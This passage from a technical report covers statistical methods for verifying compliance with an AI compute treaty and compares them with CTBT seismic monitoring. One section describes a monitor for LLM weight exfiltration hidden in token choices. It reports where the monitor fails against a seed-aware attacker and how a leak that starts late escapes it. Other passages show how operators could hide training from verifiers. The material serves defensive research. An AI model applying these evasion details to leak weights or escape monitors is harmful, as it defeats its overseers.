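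CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can pick up much smaller changes by adding up evidence for as long as it keeps coming. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a day's total exceeds the honest average. The running score *S* starts at zero, and each day the verifier calculates

*S*<sub>today</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>yesterday</sub> + *z* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. If *k* is 0.5 and three days' totals are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9 standard deviations above average, the score goes to 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.9. On honest days *z* − *k* is usually negative, so the score keeps falling back to zero. Resetting at zero prevents an operator from building up credit through years of good behavior and then spending it.

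According to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, the best choice of *k* is half the shift that the verifier wants to detect. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the log likelihood ratio is δ(*z* − δ/2), which is positive only when *z* is more than half the shift. CUSUM therefore adds up log likelihood ratios and discards the sum whenever it favors compliance. When the verifier knows the distributions before and after the shift, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) recall in *E-detectors*.

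The year-long run on 79 chips shifts the daily total by about one standard deviation, so *k* should be 0.5. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 2.6 years on average and detects the run after about 11 days, when it is 3 percent complete. Raising the threshold to 8 increases the average time between false alarms to 52 years and the detection delay to only 17 days. This trade-off is favorable because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

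CUSUM is just as sensitive to a mistaken baseline. The standard error from the pilot was 200 flags a day. If the verifier had underestimated the honest average by that much, the version with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm on a compliant fleet in about three days.

An average time between false alarms can also mislead. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes that a rule can have a long average even if its false alarms are concentrated at the start. A rule that had a 50 percent chance of raising a false alarm on the first day, and otherwise raised one after 2,000 days, would average about 1,000 days. For a new agreement, a false alarm in the first month could be far more damaging than one in the tenth year. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a test with a tighter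 guarantee. With a threshold of *A*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* steps is at most *m*/*A*. If the threshold were 1,000 and each step were a day, the chance in the first 30 days would be at most 3 percent.

### The e-process

A treaty might need an even stronger guarantee that limits the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. An e-process can provide one. The verifier acts like a gambler who starts with a balance of 1 and bets on each new observation, at odds that are never in the verifier's favor as long as the operator complies. If the balance grows large, either the verifier was very lucky or the odds were not what the operator claimed.

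*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies this to a server that runs a language model and may be leaking the model's parameters through its choice of words. A trusted machine reruns each request with the same random seed, as in the test by Karvonen and colleagues. The problem closely resembles the treaty verifier's, because honest servers often fail the comparison and a patient attacker can hide among those failures. Across four models, 0.4 to 1.75 percent of honest tokens differed from the rerun, and 41 to 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one difference.

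The monitor therefore asks how surprising each mismatch is. Because rounding mostly swaps tokens that were almost tied, a mismatch is suspicious when one candidate had a clear lead. For each response, the monitor records whether it contains a mismatch with a lead above a set level. From 125 honest responses, the researchers calculated *q*, a cautious upper limit on how often this event happens in honest use. After each response, the monitor multiplies its account by

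1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ using earlier responses only, and makes no bet unless the event has been happening more often than *q*.

Suppose *q* is 10 percent and λ is 3. A response with the event multiplies the account by 3.7, and one without it multiplies it by 0.7. If an honest server produces the event exactly 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, so the account does not tend to grow. If an attack raises the rate to 40 percent, the account typically grows from 1 to 200 in about 17 responses.

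The alarm goes off when the account reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if an account starts at 1, can't go below zero and never has favorable odds, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, if α is 0.5%, the threshold is 200. If many gamblers start with 1, bet under these conditions and stop when they reach 200, their average holding can't exceed 1, so at most one in 200 of them can be holding 200. This is true however long they play, so the verifier can check the account after every response without raising the chance of a false alarm above α.

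Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set α at 0.5 percent, which sets the alarm threshold at 200. They allowed another 0.5 percent for the risk that *q* was too low, so the chance of any false alarm over the life of the monitor is at most 1 percent. They ran seven accounts with different levels and used the average, so that they didn't have to guess which size of lead would be most revealing.

The e-process was compared with a rule that raises an alarm at the first token that an earlier classifier labels dangerous. The classifier's designers had left open how to combine its results over time. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 responses. Against an attacker that could not see the random seed, the e-process detected every attacked stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. The single-token rule detected none of the attacks and raised an alarm on every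 honest stream.

An attacker that knows the seed can make changes only at near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. Detection then depends on how fast the attacker leaks data.

| Model | Honest responses with a mismatch | Slow leak caught | Medium leak caught | Fast leak caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
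| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The e-process raised no false alarms here either. The single-token rule flagged between 63 and 100 percent of these attacks, but it also flagged at least 98 percent of honest streams, so its alarms didn't help distinguish the two. The two models on which the e-process failed are mixture-of-experts models, which had more honest mismatches with wide leads. The researchers tested only four models, so they don't conclude that the architecture caused the failures.

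The experiment is better evidence for the method than for the 1 percent figure. All 1,000 honest streams for each model came from reshuffling the same 250 responses, so they aren't 1,000 independent tests of the false-alarm rate. The guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only if the monitored server has the same mix of requests, hardware and software as the one that supplied *q*, so an update could invalidate it.

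The monitor is also slow to detect violations that begin after a long honest period, because it sets its bets from the average over all past responses. If a server had produced the event in 8 percent of 10,000 responses, and an attack then raised the rate to 40 percent, the average would take 667 more responses to pass 10 percent, and until then the monitor would bet nothing. Shin and colleagues avoid this by starting a new e-process at every step and adding them up. This weakens the guarantee, because the sum limits the average frequency of false alarms but not the chance of ever having one.

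For a fleet, the verifier could give every chip its own account. If each account had up to a 1 percent lifetime chance of a false alarm, 200,000 chips could produce an average of up to 2,000 false alarms. Averaging the accounts keeps the limit at 1 percent for the whole fleet, even if the chips' results are correlated, provided no chip's odds become favorable while the operator complies. Averaging also makes detection slower. If only one chip were cheating, its account would have to reach 40 million instead of 200, which takes about 3.3 times as long at a steady rate of growth. If 960 chips were cheating, each account would have to reach about 42,000, which takes about twice as long as reaching 200. Kimpson and colleagues used the same method for their day-long power-meter test, and it caught more hidden runs than counting flagged windows did.

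### A few strong signals or many weak ones

Averaging the accounts works well when one of them grows very large, while the daily total works well when many chips each contribute a little. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) examines this difference for counts, such as the number of flags per chip. Tests that add up evidence from every count work well for many small deviations, and tests that use only the most extreme count, like the Bonferroni correction, work well for a few large ones.

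A verifier won't know in advance which kind to expect. With the hypothetical power meter again, suppose that 500 of the 200,000 chips are running hidden jobs, disguised so that the chips average 4 percent excess energy instead of 6 percent.

| Threshold | Flags expected from an honest fleet | Extra flags from hidden jobs | Excess (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31,731 | 341 | 2.1 |
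| 4% | 4,550 | 239 | 3.6 |
| 6% | 270 | 79 | 4.8 |
| 8% | 6 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

A low threshold produces so many false flags from honest jobs that the hidden jobs are hard to pick out. With a threshold of 10 percent, close to the Bonferroni threshold, about half of the days would have no flags. The violation is clearest with a threshold of 6 percent, even though more than three-quarters of the flags are false.

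Higher criticism, a method that the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1976, searches for the best threshold automatically. The verifier ranks the *m* chips' *p*-values from smallest to largest and calculates

HC = max over *k* of √*m* × (*k*/*m* − *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub>) / √[*p*<sub>(*k*)</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub>)]

For each *k*, this statistic uses the *k*th *p*-value as the threshold and measures how many standard deviations the total number of flags lies above the honest average. It then keeps the largest result. Searching over thresholds makes a high value more likely by chance, so the verifier has to set the alarm level by simulating honest fleets.

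According to *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, higher criticism can detect violations in very large samples up to the limit of what any test could detect, whereas a test based on the most extreme score needs stronger signals in some cases. Higher criticism doesn't show which chips are responsible. *Detection boundary and Higher Criticism approach for rare and weak genetic effects* (2014), a study of genetic data, describes signals so rare and weak that it is often impossible to identify them individually but still possible to detect their presence. Such a result could justify a closer inspection of the facility, but it wouldn't tell inspectors which machines to seize.

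Higher criticism depends heavily on the extreme tail of the distribution of honest scores. At the 8 percent threshold above, the verifier compares 17 or 18 flags with an expected six. If honest scores had slightly heavier tails than a bell curve, an honest fleet could easily produce 17 flags.

### Searching for clusters

The tests so far ignore where the flags come from. Training chips have to exchange data constantly, so a hidden run would probably occupy neighboring machines. Scan statistics look for such clusters. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) traces them to work in the 1960s that slid a window along a series of events and recorded the most extreme count. Martin Kulldorff later extended the method to maps, and epidemiologists now use it to find disease outbreaks.

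In the version that *Semantic Scan* (2016) describes, the verifier would compare the observed number of flags *C* with the expected number *B* for many groups of neighboring chips over many lengths of time. When *C* is greater than *B*, the usual score for counts is

*C* × ln(*C*/*B*) + *B* − *C*

which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The verifier then looks at the group with the highest score.

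Suppose the illustrative fleet consists of 200 pods of 1,000 chips, and the operator runs the year-long job on 79 chips in one pod. The telemetry classifier's daily total across the fleet rises by one standard deviation, for a score of about 0.5. Within the pod, the classifier would raise about 106 flags in a single day, compared with an expected 31. That excess is 14 standard deviations and gives a score of 57. The baseline uncertainty of 200 flags a day across the fleet kept the test on the total from detecting this run, but it hardly matters within a pod because it amounts to only one flag per pod.

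Because the search covers many overlapping groups, some group will always look unusual. *Anomaly Detection in Spatio-Temporal Data* (2023) gives the standard remedy. The verifier simulates, say, 999 compliant fleets, runs the same search on each and records the highest score. If the real fleet's highest score exceeds all 999, the *p*-value is 1 in 1,000, which already accounts for searching many groups.

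A scan can define neighbors by their connections as well as their physical position. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (2010) applies scans to groups of connected points in a network and allows a cluster to grow or move over time. A verifier could similarly scan chips that share a network switch or a customer account. An operator could respond by scattering its hidden job across all 200 pods, but the chips would then have to exchange data over slower links, and limits on those links could make the run impractical. Faults unrelated to cheating also form clusters, because the machines in a pod often share a cooling loop and receive the same firmware on the same night.

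## When many flags share one cause

The chips in a large training run work in step, so the flags they raise should start together, appear on connected machines and last as long as the job. Flags from isolated faults seldom fit this pattern. Coordination also makes training harder to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari tried four ways of hiding training spread over several GPUs, and their classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it, even though they had not trained the classifier on the disguise being tested. Correlated flags are therefore the best evidence of a violation that a verifier is likely to get.

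Flags that share one cause can produce the most dangerous false alarm. A faulty update can make thousands of compliant chips raise flags on the same night. A verifier that treats those flags as independent will count one event thousands of times, and the result will look like overwhelming proof of a violation.

### What honest chips have in common

Salpekar and colleagues report that faults in PCIe devices were negligible in an earlier version of Meta's 32,000-GPU training job but caused 122 of the 678 interruptions in the later one. Part of the increase came from the firmware bug that made disks read-only, which could affect any disk with that firmware. If operators kept their traffic records on such disks, honest sites in several countries might start failing hash challenges within weeks of each other.

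An update can also cause trouble when only some machines receive it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) lists mismatched firmware as one reason groups of GPUs fail to work together. Mismatched driver software can make the switches that connect the GPUs unavailable.

| Common cause | Chips that raise flags together | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or firmware update | All chips with the new version, at any site | Follows the order of installation |
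| Bad production batch | Chips or parts from one delivery, possibly at many sites | Often after similar amounts of use |
| Heat | Machines that share a cooling system | Follows the weather or the workload |
| Sensor drift | Chips monitored by one type of sensor | Gradual, with no clear start |
| New honest workload | Machines that run the new job | Starts and stops with the job |

Several causes that can raise many flags at once are familiar from nuclear power. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a US database that classifies equipment failures by cause, including manufacturing errors, abnormal temperatures, drifting setpoints and inadequate calibration procedures.

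A new honest workload is probably the hardest of the five to tell from a violation. Kimpson's detector flagged every window of prompt reading when he left that work out of its training recordings. When trained only on text generation, it was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

Suppose the operator of the illustrative fleet moves 2,000 chips to a new, permitted service that the telemetry classifier always flags. The daily total rises from 6,120 flags to about 8,060. If those chips were secretly training instead, the total would rise to 8,037. The permitted service might also run on neighboring machines and start on a single day, so neither the size nor the pattern of the increase would show that the operator was complying.

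### How correlation widens the normal range

The standard deviation of 77 flags a day for an honest fleet assumed that flags were independent. Suppose instead that the fleet consists of ten groups of 20,000 chips, and that the chips in each group share a site and a firmware version. Let *m* be the number of chips in a group and ρ the correlation between the flags of any two of them. If the groups don't affect each other, the variance of the daily total is

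*N* × *F* × (1 − *F*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets comes from counting pairs. Each chip contributes its own variance, plus a share ρ of that variance for every other chip in its group. With ρ at 0.01, a chip's 19,999 neighbors together contribute about 200 times as much as the chip itself:

1 + 19,999 × 0.01 ≈ 201

The standard deviation grows by a factor of about 14 (the square root of 201), from 77 to about 1,090. The 1,917 extra flags from 2,000 training chips are now less than two standard deviations above the honest average, down from 25.

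A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it takes a fairly large disturbance to produce it. One way is for each group's false-positive rate to vary from day to day with a standard deviation of

√[ρ × *F* × (1 − *F*)]

which is 1.7 percentage points in this case. The rate would often be as low as 1.4 percent or as high as 4.8 percent.

| Correlation within groups | Daily variation in a group's false-positive rate (percentage points) | Standard deviation of the fleet's total | Excess from 960 training chips (standard deviations) | Excess from 2,000 training chips (standard deviations) |
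|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.17 | 133 | 6.9 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 | 353 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1,092 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

No one appears to have published the correlation for a real fleet, so a pilot would have to measure it. A pilot on 1,000 chips at one site could not, because all the chips would belong to one group.

Adding chips to the same ten groups would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.01, the 200,000 chips give the verifier about as much information as 995 independent ones, and even infinitely large groups would only raise that to 1,000. Spreading the monitoring over more sites and firmware versions would help more.

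Monitoring for longer helps only if the disturbance changes over time. If each group's rate varied independently from day to day, the excess caused by 2,000 training chips would reach nearly ten standard deviations after 30 days. But an update may shift the rate and keep it at the new level. Averaging can't remove an error that is the same every day, just as collecting more seismic records could not correct the calibration error that led US analysts to overestimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

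### Drift that looks like cheating

A small lasting shift in the false-positive rate can produce as many flags as secret training. With 2,000 chips secretly training, the classifier flags 8,037 of the 200,000 chips, or 4.02 percent. It would flag the same number if every chip were honest but the false-positive rate had drifted from 3.06 to 4.02 percent. A drift to 3.52 percent would match the total with 960 chips secretly training, enough to complete the banned run in a month. A drift to only 3.10 percent would match the total with 79 chips, which would take a year.

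Detectors can drift by far more than that. At the same threshold, Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next. He monitored a single chip, so his result doesn't show how far the average across 200,000 chips would move. Averaging would smooth out faults that affect each chip separately, but not a change in something they all share.

The verifier may be able to tell drift from cheating by checking which chips raise the flags. If the same 2,000 chips train for five days, about 1,890 of them will be flagged every day. After a uniform drift to 4.02 percent, the flags would fall on different chips each day, and probably no chip in the fleet would be flagged five days running. This assumes an honest chip's flags are independent from day to day, but a chip that does the same unusual but permitted job every day could be flagged every day. An operator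 could also move a hidden job from chip to chip, though the job would run less efficiently.

### Grouping the flags

When the total rises, the verifier first sorts the flags by everything the chips might share, such as firmware version, site, production batch and cooling system. Suppose the fleet's total has reached 8,037, and 20,000 chips at each of two sites have just received new firmware.

| Group | Chips | Flags if the firmware is responsible | Flags if 2,000 chips at site A are training |
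|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, new firmware | 20,000 | 1,570 | 2,529 |
| Site B, new firmware | 20,000 | 1,570 | 612 |
| All sites, old firmware | 160,000 | 4,896 | 4,896 |

Both cases produce the same total number of flags, but the flags are distributed differently across the groups of chips. Sorting by firmware alone would not tell the two cases apart, because the chips with new firmware raise the same number of flags in both. The verifier has to compare chips that have the same firmware but are at different sites.

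An operator who knew this could start its hidden run on the night of the update and put 1,000 of the training chips at each site. The two columns would then be identical. But the two halves of the run would have to exchange data between sites, so limits on long-distance links would make this harder.

Operators already search for common causes, with much better access than a verifier would have. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool for stalled training jobs that collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which chips are waiting for which others. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the responsible server 97.8 percent of the time. That result may not apply to a defect shared by every server, because each test had a responsible server to find. The tool also relies on internal records that an operator might refuse to show a rival state.

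### Control chips

If grouping points to an update, the verifier can test the explanation on control chips. It picks 1,000 updated chips at random and watches them run work it knows is permitted. One day of testing would settle the matter, because the chips should raise about 79 flags if the firmware in the example is responsible and about 31, with a standard deviation of 5 or 6, if it isn't.

Detecting a smaller shift requires more control chips. If the whole fleet's flag rate had drifted from 3.06 to 4.02 percent, 1,000 control chips would raise 40 flags instead of 31, and an increase that small could easily happen by chance. The verifier would need about 3,000 control chips, or 1.5 percent of the fleet, to see a difference of three standard deviations in one day.

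The controls also have to do the same kinds of work as the rest of the fleet. Chips that repeat one fixed task might reveal a firmware fault or a drifting sensor, but they would not show the effect of a new workload that only other chips run. The verifier should choose the controls itself, preferably at short notice. An operator who knew which chips they were could trigger extra flags on them, and the verifier would then mistake a hidden run for drift.

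Comparing chips with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Meta's deterministic training exposes a bad server because that server's result differs from the others. If a firmware bug changed every server's result in the same way, the results would still match. A verifier therefore needs some control chips that still run the old firmware, or results saved from before the update.

### Notice of changes

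Operators should have to report updates, new types of workload and changes to cooling before they happen. The verifier then knows when to expect a shift and which chips it should affect. If flags start to rise two weeks before an announced update, the update didn't cause the rise.

With enough notice, the verifier could also randomize the order in which groups receive the update. If the flags then appear in that order, the update almost certainly caused them. A hidden run would have difficulty imitating this pattern, because its chips must stay connected and keep working together. Each group should be a complete cluster, to avoid the version mismatches that Borrill describes. Urgent security patches could not wait for this procedure, so the treaty would need a faster route for them, perhaps with more control chips afterward.

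### Recalibration and the violations it can hide

Once the verifier confirms that an update changed the false-positive rate, it has to measure the new rate and reset its thresholds. This could become routine, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of model and serving software separately.

Each recalibration also gives the operator another chance to mix training into the honest recordings. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may check each item against a template but must first establish that the template is genuine. He tested the effect of adding training to the recordings that define declared work for his detector. Once full fine-tuning (further training that adjusts all of a model's parameters) made up 7 percent of those recordings, the detector flagged none of a separate fine-tuning run. It raised no extra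 alarms on declared work, so the alarm rate there gave no sign of the failure. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings being made, under conditions in which the operator cannot train.

A patient operator might be able to hide training without tampering with any recording session. Suppose the verifier resets its baseline each month to the fleet's recent average and treats any monthly change below 200 flags a day as ordinary drift. The operator adds 100 secretly training chips each month, which raises the daily total by about 96 flags. Each increase is within the allowance, and the next reset adds it to the baseline. After 20 months, 2,000 chips are training and no alarm has gone off. By then they have done 630,000 chip-days of work, enough for more than 20 of the banned runs.

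The verifier can prevent this by keeping the original baseline as well as the current one. If the treaty required an explanation whenever the two differed by more than 200 flags a day, the operator in this example would reach the limit in the third month. The explanation should have to pass a test on control chips, because otherwise the operator could blame the rise on its latest update. A strict limit would also catch honest operators whose hardware is aging, so the parties would sometimes have to agree to replace the original baseline. They should base the new one on witnessed work rather than on whatever the fleet happened to be doing.

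### Independent channels and the beta factor

All these remedies rely on one kind of detector, which can repeat the same error thousands of times. In 1983, for example, sunlight on high clouds made a Soviet early-warning satellite report several missile launches. A second detector that works on different physical principles is less likely to produce the same error at the same time.

Reliability engineers use a simple model, Fleming's beta-factor model, to estimate how much a second channel helps. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that disable all the redundant components at once rather than that component alone. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares repair policies under 31 models of component failure, all calibrated to the same beta factor for pairs of components.

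The same reasoning can be applied to false flags. If two channels each have a false-positive rate *F*, the chance that both flag an honest chip is

β*F* + [(1 − β)*F*]<sup>2</sup>

The first term covers mistakes with a common cause, and the second covers separate mistakes that happen to coincide. With one test per chip per day in the illustrative fleet, the verifier would receive the following numbers of false double flags.

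| False-positive rate of each channel | Fully independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 187 | 245 | 764 |
| 1% | 20 | 40 | 216 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

Common causes matter more as the individual channels improve. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a beta factor of 10 percent produces 100 times as many false double flags as full independence would. Common causes also make a double flag weaker evidence. If two channels each had the telemetry classifier's error rates, a double flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 if the channels were independent, but only about 260 with a beta factor of 10 percent.

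The values of β in the table are illustrative because nobody seems to have measured β for treaty detectors. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that measuring it would take a long time. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues estimate that 1.07 percent of failure events disable both pumps in a pair, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 2 percent. When the cause is environmental, the share rises to 3.47 percent. US plants recorded only 13 common-cause events of all kinds from 2017 to 2020, compared with 164 from 1997 to 2001. With so few recent cases, the estimates are getting harder to update, and a new treaty body would start with no cases.

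The channels proposed for AI chips can also raise false flags for the same reason, even when their designs differ. An external current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested would expose false telemetry and would not share the chip's sensor faults, but it would still measure the power consumption of the same job. If permitted work makes a chip draw current as training does, the probe and the chip's telemetry may both flag it, and a facility power meter might too. Classifiers trained on similar examples may make the same mistakes even if their sensors have nothing in common.

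Rahman and Tajdari argue for monitoring at the level of the chip, the cluster and the facility, because a cheater would then have to evade all three at once. This reasoning holds for misses but not for false positives, because one unusual but honest job can raise flags at all three levels. To test whether such a job is honest, the verifier needs a channel that does not depend on power use, such as recomputing a sample of the work or checking the network traffic. Even these checks share some causes of false alarms with the power sensors. A firmware update could change both a chip's power draw and its rounding, so that the power sensor raises a flag and the recomputed result no longer matches.

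## How nuclear test monitoring separates explosions from earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, and its organization in Vienna has run a worldwide detection network for about 25 years. Its analysts look for very rare violations among many harmless events, using detectors that often respond to the same cause. Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events in the organization's reviewed bulletins from 2000 to 2024. Only six were known nuclear tests, all by North Korea, which gives a base rate of about 1 in 136,000.

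### From a tremor to a reviewed event

The CTBTO had certified 293 of the network's 321 planned stations by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations record ground motion, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Underground tests show up mainly at the seismic stations.

Software at the organization's data center compares the most recent ground motion at each station with the average over a longer period. When the ratio crosses a threshold, the software records a detection, the equivalent of a flag on one chip. Other software then uses the arrival times at different stations to find a place and time for an event that could explain several detections. The event enters the official list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, only if at least three of the main seismic stations detected it and an analyst confirms it.

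*Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021) estimates that, under this rule, each station could make about 500 false detections a day before the network produced one false event a day. A wave may arrive up to three seconds before or after its predicted time, so each station has a six-second window. If false detections occur at random, the chance that one of a station's 500 falls in a given window is 500 × 6/86,400, or 3.5 percent. The chance that this happens at three independent stations is 0.035³, or about 4 in 100,000. There are 14,400 such windows in a day, so the network would produce an average of 0.6 false events a day.

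By the same arithmetic, a two-station rule would let through 17 false events a day, and a four-station rule one every seven weeks. The estimate leaves out the 19,600 ways of choosing three stations from the 50 planned, which would raise the number of false events, and the checks on each wave's direction, which would lower it. Kitov and colleagues allow for some of this by keeping their prototype to 60 to 150 false detections per station per day.

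Independent detections matter as much here as they do for chips. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes a false aftershock that satisfied the three-station rule. The three stations were close together, in Norway and Finland, and in line with both the main earthquake and an unrelated one some 2,000 kilometers from it. Waves from the unrelated earthquake crossed the stations much as an aftershock's would have, so the second and third detections added little evidence to the first. Large earthquakes can also trigger false events. Kitov and colleagues had tuned a sensitive detector for North Korea's test site to produce one false event a month, and it produced three on the day of the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan. They could dismiss all three because the apparent magnitudes were much too large for signals that matched so poorly.

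Analysts reject many of the events the software proposes. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) examined 587,407 events from ten years of the first automatic list in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*. Only 42 percent matched an event that analysts had accepted. The software built events from the stations that detected something, whereas analysts also check which stations should have detected the event but did not. If a sensitive station near the supposed source recorded nothing, the event is probably false.

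Cohen and colleagues built this reasoning into a simple statistical model. With its threshold set to keep 95 percent of valid events, the model rejected 59 percent of false ones, compared with 30 percent for a version that used only an event's depth, magnitude and station counts. A more complex model rejected 72 percent, but its decisions would be harder to explain to a government. The researchers kept an event's location out of the final decision, even though including it might improve accuracy, because a state could exploit a rule that treated some places as less suspicious.

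*International Data Centre* (2012), a comparison of two bulletins, reports that analysts spend at least half their working time on the smallest events, looking for a third station and checking alternative explanations. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved NET-VISA, a program that uses Bayesian statistics to combine detections into events, as the analysts' new starting point.

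The organization also tests for missed events. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* describes a trial that compared the analysts' bulletin for three days in September 2024 with one produced independently several weeks later. To pass, the analysts' bulletin had to contain at least 98 percent of the events in the independent one. A chip verifier could similarly test its analysts on old cases with known answers.

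### Screening out natural events

An event in the reviewed bulletin is almost certainly real, but it could be an earthquake, a mine blast or a bomb. The data center's software therefore looks for evidence of a natural cause.

Depth is the simplest criterion, because nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometers down. Carmichael (2021), in *Hypothesis Tests on Rayleigh Wave Radiation Pattern Shapes*, says current drilling can reach about 7 kilometers. But depth estimates for small events can be uncertain by much more than 7 kilometers. For events at sea, the software can also use underwater sound.

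The next criterion depends on how the source moves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which mainly creates compressional (P) waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which creates stronger shear (S) waves and surface waves. Seismologists therefore compare an event's body-wave magnitude, calculated from P waves that have traveled through the Earth, with its surface-wave magnitude. North Korea's 2017 test had a body-wave magnitude of 6.07 but a surface-wave magnitude of only 4.91, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would usually have much stronger surface waves. The surface waves from North Korea's first test, in 2006, were too weak to measure, so this comparison may not be possible for small explosions.

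Stations within a few hundred kilometers can compare the P and S waves directly. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) did this for the six North Korean tests and six aftershocks. It found that the two groups were at least 20 standard deviations apart, but warned that the result might not hold for natural earthquakes in the same area.

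The software calculates a P/S score for this purpose but does not use it. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* (Villagrán, Mialle and Graham) reports that the states' working group decided that using the score would increase the risk of screening out an explosion. One score that clearly indicates a natural cause is enough to remove an event, whatever the other scores are, so each criterion must be safe to use on its own.

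Villagrán and colleagues give the results for the 34,849 events in the 2024 bulletin.

| Category | Rule | Share of events | Events in 2024 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out | At least one score points to a natural cause | 29.9% | 10,400 |
| Not considered | Body-wave magnitude below 3.5 | 37.7% | 13,100 |
| Insufficient data | Too little data for any score | 18.0% | 6,300 |
| Not screened out | At least one score, but none points to a natural cause | 14.4% | 5,000 |

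The software removes only the first group, so the screened bulletin for 2024 still had about 24,400 events. The share of events the software removes rises with magnitude, from about 45 percent just above magnitude 3.5 to 95 percent for the largest.

The most important design choice is that the data center never declares an event to be a nuclear test. It screens out events that look clearly natural and leaves the member states to judge the rest, using the full bulletin and the underlying data. In 2024, about 14 events a day were labeled "not screened out". The last known nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017, so none of these events is known to have been one. If each had counted as an accusation, there would have been about 5,000 false accusations that year. They caused no diplomatic crisis because the label means only that the software found no proof of a natural cause.

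Governments seem to prefer doing their own filtering. The data center's full reviewed bulletin has 117 subscriptions, while its screened bulletin has 15.

### Trading misses for false positives

The data center sets its screening rules cautiously because missing a test would be so serious. In *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2025) assign a number to that harm, as in the cost-based thresholds discussed earlier. They used 280 past events, 155 explosions and 125 earthquakes. Each event had up to five seismic measurements, but more than half of the values were missing. Their method estimates the probability that an event was an explosion and can learn from incomplete records, whereas an older method could learn only from the 25 events with complete records.

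| Method | Explosions missed | Earthquakes labeled as explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 51% | 1% |
| New method, complete records only | 41% | 3% |
| New method, all records | 12% | 18% |
| New method, all records, misses count double | 9% | 24% |

Treating a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm lowers the probability needed to label an event an explosion from one half to one third. If the rates in the last two rows applied to the whole 2024 bulletin, this change would add about 2,100 false suspicions a year and catch three more explosions out of every 100.

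Those rates would not apply directly, because the method estimated how common explosions are from the same collection, where more than half of the events were explosions. With a realistic base rate, it would label far fewer events as explosions and miss more of the real ones.

In a second experiment, Koermer and colleagues used artificial data to vary the number of measurements. With four measurements, treating a miss as twice as bad as a false positive, rather than equally bad, cut misses from 45 to 23 percent but raised false positives from 8 to 24 percent. With ten, the same change cut misses from 15 to 11 percent and raised false positives from 4 to 7 percent. When the two errors were treated as equally bad, going from four measurements to ten reduced both. Parties that disagree about how bad a miss is would therefore have less to argue about if they first added more kinds of evidence.

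### The Kara Sea event

On August 16, 1997, less than a year after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, stations recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. US intelligence had also noticed activity at the site, and some officials suspected a secret test. The press reported the suspicion within two weeks, and the US government asked Russia for an explanation.

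More careful analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. Outside seismologists argued that it was an earthquake, based on its location and strong S waves. In November the CIA concluded that the event was not a nuclear test and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity on land.

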